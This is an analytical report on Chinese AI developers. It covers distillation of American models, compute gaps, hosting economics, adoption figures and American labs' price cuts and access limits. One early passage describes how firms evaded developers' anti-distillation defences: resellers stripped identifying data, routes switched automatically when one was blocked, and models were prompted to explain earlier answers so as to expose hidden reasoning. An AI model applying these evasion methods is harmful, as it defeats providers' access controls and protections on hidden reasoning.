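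Companies can quickly collect answers from one another's models. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Training on the answers takes longer, but a developer can start on the day a rival's model goes on sale. Meituan took nine to 16 months to adopt published methods.

OpenAI made similar accusations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini but didn't name a company. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups, mostly Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. But he said the copies didn't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to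 steal US AI technology* (2026).

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the accusations against each. The agencies say that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. They also say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

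The agencies describe several ways companies got around the developers' defences. Companies sent requests through resellers that removed identifying information, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. Some asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can reveal steps that the developer normally hides.

None of the six is a non-traditional developer. Five are specialist labs and the sixth, Alibaba, is a platform company. The list omits Meituan, Xiaomi, Ant, Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, as well as Tencent and ByteDance.

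Researchers at the consumer company Meituan have helped distil an American model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a story that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. It found a February 2026 paper by researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. Reuters did not report that this distillation involved fake accounts or collection on an industrial scale.

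The consumer companies may also benefit from American models without using them directly. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can freely distil them from that developer's model. If Xiaomi trained on DeepSeek's answers, for example, its own models might pick up some of Claude's traits and abilities. There is no public evidence of how much this happens.

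### The reply from Beijing

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) add in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies published no evidence. The agencies listed the models and methods involved, but the American companies that sell the models hold most of the records that could prove the charges.

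The ministry also accuses Washington of a double standard. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that in July the ministry said many American companies distilled Chinese models. This is probably true, but the comparison has limits because many of the Chinese models have the permissive MIT licence, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Anthropic's complaint is also largely about fake accounts.

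Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments.

### How much distillation explains

American officials say distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

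CNAS leans towards the American view for several reasons. Chinese developers are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and they would be wasting money on distillation if it did not help. China also has fewer businesses that sell expert-written training data, so its developers have to get such data elsewhere. Some Chinese researchers have themselves criticised the industry's reliance on shortcuts. These reasons suggest that distillation is useful, but they don't show how much it helps.

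Measuring how much distillation helped a Chinese model would require training it twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the data nor the model, and CNAS estimates that training runs of this size would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come close to American ones on science and coding tests but do worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain that pattern, since coding skills may be easier to copy, but so could a decision to use scarce computing power on skills that customers pay for.

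DeepSeek's published methods support a mixed explanation, in which it did its own research and also trained on other models' answers. For V3.2, it trained specialist versions of its own model in areas such as mathematics and coding and used them as teachers. It also built more than 1,800 practice environments for agents and spent over 10% as much compute on the later stages of training as on pretraining. A lab that relied almost entirely on copied answers would have little need for this work. But the V3.2 report does not list everything DeepSeek trained on, and DeepSeek could just as well have done this work in addition to training on data from Claude.

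### A tenfold gap in computing power

Many AI companies have far less computing power than the companies they borrow from. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether such labs could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying other people's, or training on stronger models' answers.

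Its argument turns on who benefits from each of these. If *C* is a lab's compute and *E* is how efficiently it uses that compute, the gap that matters is

$$\text{effective gap} = \frac{C_{\text{rich}} \times E_{\text{rich}}}{C_{\text{poor}} \times E_{\text{poor}}}$$

Suppose the richer lab has ten times the compute of the poorer one. If a published method doubles everyone's efficiency, the richer lab still has ten times the effective compute, but a method that triples only the poorer lab's efficiency cuts that ratio to about 3.3.

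Epoch AI doesn't expect labs with less compute to invent better methods faster than labs with more, because testing ideas takes compute and the richest labs can pay more for talent. Most of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Labs with less compute still have strong researchers and good reasons to save compute, and DeepSeek's latent attention is an example of what they can invent.

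Developers can copy a method more easily than they can invent one. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of o1. But a lab that knew a rival's secret on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't replaced their own research. Richer labs can copy too, and more easily, because DeepSeek and Meituan publish their methods while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do not.

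Distillation mainly helps the weaker side, because a lab with the best model has nothing better to distil from except its own larger models. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold but does not close it. Smaller models absorb less. Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in real use, and they still need their own reinforcement learning to become good at long tasks. Richer labs can also withhold their best models from the public.

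Results since April mostly fit this view. Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly caught up on one index in July, but by late November the best open model was far behind again. Xiaomi's September tie with xAI's Grok 4.7 shows that a developer with much less compute can match one of the richer labs. But xAI was not leading the field, and Epoch AI had already suspected that earlier Grok models used their compute inefficiently.

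The lags measured earlier allow a rough check on the "several-fold" estimate. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year. A lab with a tenth of the compute and the same efficiency would be 12 months behind, and a lag of *m* months would mean a gap in effective compute of 10^(*m*/12). Open models trailed by four to six months on public tests in the spring, which implies a gap of 2.2 to 3.2 times. Poorer labs with a tenth of the compute would therefore have been three to five times as efficient as the richer labs, about what Epoch AI guessed.

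The same calculation is less favorable to them on private tests. A lag of eight to ten months implies an effective compute gap of 4.6 to 6.8 times and an efficiency gain of only about twofold. If the frontier grew twentyfold a year instead, a tenfold gap in compute would amount to about nine months, and the private tests would show almost no efficiency gain. The growth rate is an assumption, and the tenfold figure describes two labs rather than the whole Chinese industry, so these numbers can't support a firm conclusion. But they show that the case for catching up through borrowing depends heavily on public tests.

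Particular skills can pass between developers faster than general ability, as Epoch AI expected. The House committees report that in September, five months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared, an American developer found Z.ai's newest open model comparable to it at building complete cyberattacks. Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale, so Z.ai probably could not have distilled it directly in bulk. Z.ai's model may have gained the skill from other American models or from Z.ai's own training, and the committees do not distinguish between the two.

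Some Chinese developers doubt that they are catching up. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, citing a lack of compute for the later stages of training as one reason. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said much the same about the gap between China and the United States. Developers can't get that compute from one another's published methods or model weights. Xiaomi and Meituan can buy it with money from phones and food delivery, as long as they can get the chips.

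## How released models reach users

Developers need chips to train a model, and anyone who runs the published weights needs chips too. Few organisations have enough for the largest models, so most users depend on a hosting provider.

### What it takes to run LongCat-2.0

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and needs 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An AI server typically has eight chips, which hold only 1.13 terabytes in total if each has 141 gigabytes, so the model does not fit on one such server. The older LongCat-Flash, with 560 billion parameters, fits, according to LMSYS (2025), a group that works on software for running models.

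The real files are larger than this estimate. In an August review of Meituan's model, the software company eesel put the version that people run at 2.05 terabytes. The full-precision version is 3.55 terabytes. At two bytes per number, that is nearly 1.8 trillion numbers, so the download probably contains parts that the headline count leaves out, such as the small blocks that predict several tokens ahead.

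The main program for running the model is SGLang. Its developers list two set-ups for Meituan's files: one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or two servers with a total of 16 older chips.

Even the B300 server has only about 69 gigabytes left for the keys and values of users' texts after loading the weights and leaving a safety margin. A text of 262,144 tokens, the longest that the released settings allow, needs 11.5 gigabytes, so the server can process six at once, or about 64 texts of 24,000 tokens. Meituan advertises a context window of a million tokens, nearly four times the limit in those settings.

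Even compressed to about 2.5 bits per parameter, LongCat-2.0 takes up 477 gigabytes, according to pipenetwork's *LongCat-2.0-2bit*. That is too much in practice for a computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. Compression this heavy also usually makes a model's answers worse.

A company renting the B300 server at $4 per chip-hour would pay $768 a day. At Meituan's list price of $0.75 per million input tokens and $2.95 per million output tokens, a coding job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs about $1.05. The company would need to run about 730 of these jobs a day before the server became cheaper than Meituan's own service, or about 1,800 at Meituan's promotional price in August. A hosting provider can reach those volumes by combining many customers' requests, but most companies can't reach them alone.

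### Hosts, routers and finished products

Software developers often reach hosting providers, many of them American, through a router such as OpenRouter. The developer's program names a model, and the router passes the request to a host that offers it. The developer can ask for the fastest host or the one that is most accurate when the model operates other software.

Most people use a model that the maker of a shopping app, help desk or coding tool chose for them. The maker adds its own instructions and data, and may also train the model further and rename it.

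LongCat-2.0 has attracted few outside hosts. In early August, Hugging Face listed no outside company that ran it, and 24 people had requested one. Meituan's documentation for its own service mentioned only WeChat and Alipay as ways to pay, and few people outside China use either. That left OpenRouter as the practical route for most foreign developers. With so few hosts, the text they sent through OpenRouter probably still went to Meituan, so they lost one of the main benefits of open weights, which is being able to use a model without sending data to its developer.

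### How much cheaper Chinese models are

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes, in an account of the House committees' November report, that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models suited to routine tasks can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones. Both figures are maximums, and many comparisons give a much smaller gap.

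The last column gives the cost of the coding job described above, which uses a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. All the models in the table are open-weight.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Ergo | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.30 |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0, list price | $0.75 | $2.95 | $1.05 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.52 |
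| Meituan's LongCat-2.0, promotional price | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.42 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.17 |

Amazon's model is two and a half times as expensive as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, based on Xiaomi prices that Amplifying's *MiMo Code* (2026) last checked in October. The very large price ratios come from comparing Chinese models with the most capable closed ones. In August, LongCat-2.0's promotional price was about a twentieth of Claude Opus 5's, but a fifth of the price of Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5. American companies also sell cheap closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens in August, much less than LongCat-2.0's list price.

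The price per token can also mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same job. OpenRouter's usage panel for LongCat-2.0 shows that about 94% of the tokens the model generated were intermediate reasoning, which customers pay for at the output rate. A model with a low token price can cost more per finished task than an expensive one if it reasons at length. The House committees compared prices for hosted models and did not estimate what it costs a company to run one itself.

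### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the fullest count of downloads, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. The Chinese total passed the American one in summer 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, more than four-fifths of the Chinese total.

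The committees' report puts Chinese models' share of downloads over the preceding year at 41%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Lambert and Brand's totals imply a larger share, about 62% for the year to March. The committees' figure probably covers every kind of model on the site, including those that only sort images or transcribe speech.

Automated requests inflate the counts for small models most, and about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. To compare models more fairly, they divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age:

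$$\text{relative adoption} = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

A model's score is its number of downloads in its first *t* days divided by the tenth-highest number for models in its size group. Qwen3.5-4B had 751,000 downloads after 14 days, and the tenth-ranked model in its group had 84,000, so it scored 8.9. American models do much better on this measure than on raw downloads. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek's V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 never reached 1.

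The consumer companies barely appear in these figures. Lambert and Brand track Xiaomi and Ant's inclusionAI without giving a total for either, and they do not track Meituan. In late May, none of the three companies had a model among the ten most downloaded with more than 250 billion parameters. The tenth had 3.8 million downloads, so Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash must have had fewer. Meituan's own page for LongCat-2.0 showed 1,479 monthly downloads by September, down from 3,240 in early August. Those two counts are probably a little low, since the smaller files that most people run have a separate page.

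Derivative models, which people make by further training someone else's weights, are a better sign that outsiders are building on a release. Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026. Qwen accounted for 69%, leaving about 1% for all other Chinese developers combined, including DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Ant. The count excludes derivatives that their makers keep private or don't label with the name of the base model.

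### Tokens and research papers

Xiaomi's position is very different on OpenRouter, where MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, was by January handling 27.2% of the tokens that went to the ten most-used open models, close behind DeepSeek's 31.1%. Xiaomi was still in the site's top five in July.

OpenRouter's figures are biased in both directions. A company that uses only Claude has little reason to go through a router, so OpenRouter's customers are probably more interested in cheap open models than the average buyer. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, but that share can't be assumed to hold for American business as a whole. The committees also warn that router data could greatly understate how widespread Chinese models are, because it leaves out private servers.

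Research papers provide a measure of model use that doesn't depend on any one website. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for cases where researchers had used a language model, not merely mentioned one. Among the 16,125 papers from the first half of 2026 that used only one family of models, 44.2% used OpenAI's GPT models, 22.0% used Qwen, 3.0% used DeepSeek and 0.1% used Moonshot's Kimi.

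Dunivin gives no separate figures for Xiaomi, Meituan or Ant, but the totals limit how high they could be. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in single-family papers. Without Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, about 250 papers remain for all other Chinese developers, or 1.5% of the 16,125. Research takes months to publish, so a model released in December 2025 had little time to appear in these papers.

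After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that among papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Much of Qwen's popularity in research may therefore come from Chinese researchers choosing a Chinese model.

| Measure | Leading Chinese family | Xiaomi | Meituan | Ant |
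|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | Qwen, 942 million by March | No total; large models below 3.8 million each in May | Not tracked; 1,479 in a month for LongCat-2.0 | No total; large models below 3.8 million each in May |
| New derivatives, February | Qwen, 69% | Part of about 1% | Not tracked | Part of about 1% |
| OpenRouter tokens | DeepSeek, 31.1% of open-model tokens in January | 27.2% in January; top five in July | Top three while free | Outside the top five in July |
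| Single-family research papers, January to June | Qwen, 22.0% | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |

Xiaomi has a large share of one market: developers who buy tokens through a router. Ant has no clear presence on any of the four measures, although it has published models with a trillion parameters. Meituan's only strong result came while its model was free.

### Free tokens

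Users who pay nothing have no reason to limit their use, so free offers can greatly raise a model's token count. LongCat-2.0 ran on OpenRouter as "Owl Alpha" from late April to 30 June. Build Fast with AI's *LongCat-2.0 Review* (2026) reports that it processed 10.1 trillion tokens a month and 559 billion a day. The two figures can't both be averages, because 559 billion a day is about 17 trillion a month, so the daily figure is more likely a peak. The same review ranks Owl Alpha first among models used with Hermes Agent, a program for running AI agents, and second among those used with Anthropic's Claude Code.

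One developer on Reddit reported using more than 3.6 billion tokens of Owl Alpha to build several apps. At Meituan's list price, that much new input would have cost $2,700, or $54 if all of it had been cached from earlier requests. The developer found the model dependable at following a plan, though not especially clever. The praise may be sincere, but few people would have used the model that much at full price.

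Build Fast with AI writes that Meituan claimed Owl Alpha, an anonymous model on OpenRouter, as its own on launch day, while eesel's reviewer says the company has never acknowledged it. Either way, Owl Alpha was very likely Meituan's model. It disappeared from OpenRouter on the day of Meituan's launch, a user who compared the two services found the same delays and replies, and an example in Meituan's documentation still showed the model identifying itself as "OWL".

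Use seems to have collapsed once people had to pay. The OpenRouter panel that eesel consulted showed 2.16 million output tokens from LongCat-2.0. If that was one day's output, and the model processed 100 input tokens for each output token, total use was about 0.2 billion tokens a day, less than a thousandth of Owl Alpha's 559 billion. The comparison is only suggestive because eesel's review does not give the panel's time period.

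Xiaomi gave tokens away more openly. On 28 April, soon after its models reached a trillion tokens a day, it began offering developers 100 trillion free tokens, according to CnTechPost's *Xiaomi launches 100 trillion token plan to boost AI agent ecosystem* (2026). Successful applicants received subscriptions worth up to 659 yuan. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) reports that the last tokens went out on the afternoon of 26 May. The company gave away an average of about 3.5 trillion a day, more than three times its earlier daily traffic.

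The giveaway was probably cheap for a company of Xiaomi's size. The largest subscription included 1.6 billion credits. If a credit bought one token, 62,500 of these subscriptions would have used up the 100 trillion tokens. At list price, they would have cost about 41 million yuan ($6 million), roughly a quarter of one percent of Xiaomi's AI budget for the year.

Tech Buzz China reported that MiMo ranked first on OpenRouter while Xiaomi was giving away free tokens, but the giveaway may not have directly caused the ranking. Xiaomi provided the tokens as subscriptions to its own service, and OpenRouter's count would not include requests sent straight to Xiaomi. The publicity may have brought in other users, or Xiaomi may have also offered free access on OpenRouter.

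Demand for MiMo continued after the giveaway ended. Three months later, in late August, MiMo-V2.5 was handling about 9.9 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, third among all models, according to Amplifying. That is 1.4 trillion a day through one router, more than Xiaomi's total daily traffic when it announced the giveaway. These users were paying, but at the much lower prices that Xiaomi had set in May. If Xiaomi had charged $0.435 per million for every token, the price of new input to MiMo-V2.5-Pro, it would have earned $4.3 million a week, about a tenth of its weekly spending on AI. It presumably earned far less, because agents mostly resend text that the server has already processed, and Xiaomi charges a fraction of that price for such text.

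### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The best evidence about companies that build Chinese models into their products comes from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, over seven months and published their findings on 20 November. The committees' first letters asked Airbnb and Anysphere why they had chosen these models and what contact they had with the Chinese developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

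Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered limited flexibility.

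Airbnb's volumes show why a company might care about the price of tokens. Suppose the model reads 5,000 tokens for each of the 250,000 summaries. At $0.14 per million tokens, the price of Xiaomi's cheapest model in the table above, the reading would cost $175 a day, or about $64,000 a year. At 30 times the price, it would cost $1.9 million a year. Airbnb could afford either, but it has little reason to pay more if the cheap model's summaries are good enough.

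DoorDash engineers have downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Together, the 25 might have cost as little as $125,000. DoorDash says it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months. It also treats the models' output as untrusted and checks the files before using them, according to Uren.

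Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or has paid one, so Alibaba has earned nothing directly from the millions of Airbnb conversations that Qwen handles each month. Those conversations would not appear in Alibaba's sales or on OpenRouter.

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built the product's main in-house coding model, Composer 2, by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Anysphere has since told the committees that it plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint. Grok is an obvious alternative, since Cursor has helped train it and SpaceX, which develops it, bought Cursor in August.

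The models the committees identified at Airbnb and Cursor come from Alibaba, a platform company, and Moonshot, a specialist lab. Press accounts of the report don't name DoorDash's 25 model families, so some could be Xiaomi's or Meituan's. So far, no large American company has been confirmed to have built a product on a model from one of the consumer newcomers. Such a product could exist without outsiders knowing, just as Composer 2's origins were hidden at first.

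## How American developers have responded

American developers lose a possible sale each time a company like Airbnb picks a free Chinese model. In 2026 they cut prices, published more open-weight models, released closed models faster and limited access to their strongest models. Chinese releases clearly helped push prices down at the cheap end of the market, but had much less to do with the limits on access.

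### Price cuts

OpenAI cut the prices of its GPT-5.6 models within weeks of launching them, which makes the cuts a good test of what drives prices. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, listed the launch prices on 26 June. The last two columns of the table show the cost of the previous section's coding job, which reads a million tokens and writes 100,000.

| Model | Launch price per million tokens, input / output | Price after the cut | Date of cut | Coding job before | Coding job after |
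|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 30 July | $1.60 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | 30 July | $4.00 | $3.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | 21 August | $8.00 | $6.00 |

Luna used to cost more than Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which does the same job for $1.05 at list price. Luna now costs less than Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at $0.52.

OpenAI attributes its price cuts to efficiency. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol rewrote some of the low-level programs that run the models on chips, which helped lower serving costs by 20%, and ran experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the cost of a token falls to 0.80 / 1.15, or about 70% of what it was. That would cover Terra's 20% price cut but not Luna's 80% cut, which would require costs to fall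 to a fifth of what they were.

OpenAI also mentions better request routing and other improvements without giving figures, so its costs may have fallen further. But it had put Luna on general sale only three weeks earlier and presumably knew most of those costs then, so much of Luna's price cut probably came out of OpenAI's margin. Sol's cut also looks like a sales decision. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the new price was promotional and would last at least until 21 November.

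It is harder to tell which competitors OpenAI was responding to. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 two weeks before the July cuts. According to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026), DeepSeek was charging about 28 cents for output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes American labs fighting to keep customers who were switching to Chinese models.

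OpenAI was already considering price cuts before Kimi K3 existed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported on 11 June that OpenAI was considering them because it expected Anthropic to cut first. Other American companies also had cheap models. In mid-July, before Luna's price fell, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost at $0.21 per task, against $0.26 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, $0.31 for Grok 4.5 and $0.32 for Z.ai's open GLM-5.2. Luna was already the cheapest of the four, and an 80% cut takes it to about $0.04, which is lower than OpenAI needed to go to undercut GLM-5.2. It may have been competing with DeepSeek's V4 Flash, whose output still cost less than a quarter of Luna's new price, or with Google. On the day of the cut, Willison (2026) moved a demonstration site from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna.

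Anthropic also made cheaper models available. It launched Claude Opus 5 in July at half the price of Fable 5, then its strongest public model, and cut the price of Opus by 20% in September.

Prices rose at the top of the market. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times Sol's price. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* gives the same $10 input price for Anthropic's Fable 5. Astra still cost less per task because it used fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task. So American developers cut prices most for work that open models could also do, and charged more where open models could not yet compete.

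In November, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI took about two months to undercut its own best model, and no open-weight model had caught up with Astra by then.

### How much of the fall is efficiency

Prices for a given level of ability would be falling fast without Chinese competitors, though probably not this fast. Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. OpenAI says that Luna does the work of a year-old frontier model for roughly 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. Figures from the investment research company Morningstar, reported in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, show the price of the same text at the same performance falling from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents this autumn. That is a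 slower rate of about sevenfold a year.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of competition. The price of a given score falls when developers train smaller models to the same standard, when chips improve, and when sellers accept thinner margins. GPT-6.2 Sol is a new model, so better training may explain most of its advantage over Astra. But it lowered the cost of a given score by 85% in two months, while Epoch's rate implies a drop of about a third. Either the new model was an unusually large improvement or OpenAI had priced Astra far above its running cost.

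Some of the efficiency gain may also come from Chinese developers, if OpenAI or Google uses published methods such as DeepSeek's sparse attention.

### American open-weight models

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, about half a year after DeepSeek's R1. Google publishes the Gemma family, now in its fourth generation, and Nvidia publishes Nemotron. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, and Amazon followed with Ergo in December. Scientific American points out that OpenAI and Google still keep their most capable models closed.

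Some of these companies have the same motive as Xiaomi. Nvidia sells chips, and Axios reports that the company expects customisable models to increase demand for them. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for training models further, and designed Inkling to be easy to adapt. In Lambert and Brand's July podcast, *Open models recap*, Lambert describes Inkling as a trillion-parameter model with "decent but not frontier scores". He thinks a developer can win a great many users without the best scores if its model is easy to fine-tune for real jobs.

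The best American open-weight model is well behind the best Chinese one. Raschka estimates that Ergo trails the closed frontier by about twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Thinking Machines' newest release, Inkling 2 Mini, scored 20 on the Intelligence Index in November, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparison is a little unfair because Inkling 2 Mini scores notably well for the number of parameters it activates. The House committees' November report recommended building up American open models.

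Chinese competition probably encouraged these releases, but not all of the timing fits that explanation. Inkling came out the day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Inkling can't have been a response to that announcement.

Kimi K3 provoked a political response from the industry. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the US government not to put new limits on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and in a statement published by Anthropic he argued instead for chip controls and rigorous testing before release.

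OpenAI's position was less consistent. Five days before that report, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw the warnings as self-interested, and the companies' finances give that view some support. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all earn most of their money from something other than selling access to models, so cheap models hurt them less. Anthropic's prospectus states that "substantially all" of the company's revenue comes from its AI tools.

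### A new model every 51 days

OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the early-scaling era and every 120 days in the reasoning era, according to Cloutier and colleagues. At that rate, they can release about three more models in the 4.8 months that Kimi K2.6 took to pass Claude Opus 4.5.

Chinese developers are at most part of the reason for the shorter interval between releases. It had already fallen from 213 days to 120 in the reasoning era, which began four months before R1. OpenAI and Anthropic also have strong reasons to race each other. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue this year, largely by selling coding tools, and neither has held the top of the rankings for long. AI speeds up the work too; OpenAI, for example, used Sol to monitor training runs and step in when problems arose. The average interval also depends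 on which releases are counted, because a modest update shortens it as much as a new generation does.

Anthropic's accounts suggest another motive for continuing to release new models. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue last quarter, so a company that paused releases for half a year would be selling products that its customers had mostly abandoned.

### Limits on who can use the best models

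OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June but, at the US government's request, first released it only to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. It released the model more widely about two weeks later. Anthropic has held some models back for longer. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models, but not the weights, so that they can find and fix security flaws.

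The companies say they limit access because the models are dangerous, and that is probably their main reason. Amodei has argued for years that developers lose control of a frontier model once they publish its weights. The companies also have a commercial reason for caution, because limiting access makes distillation harder.

Restrictions reduce the companies' sales and make it easier for open models to compete. Anthropic's prospectus says that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints.

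### The argument about commodities

A commodity is a product that buyers choose on price because every seller's version is about the same. If AI models become commodities, competition will push their price towards the cost of running them, and their developers will struggle to recover their training costs. Hosting providers speed this up because they can sell an open-weight model without paying to train it.

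Supporters of this view point out that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. Semafor reported that by June some customers were already reserving the best models for complex tasks, saving up to 95% on their total bill. Cloutier and colleagues add that Fireworks, an American hosting provider, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Anthropic has warned investors that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow".

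Lambert argued the opposite in February, saying that open models make a task very cheap once they can do it, but that by then the closed labs have found more valuable tasks that only their models can do. Lambert therefore expected open models to stay six to nine months behind. Though one of the best-known advocates of open models, Lambert still pays for closed ones.

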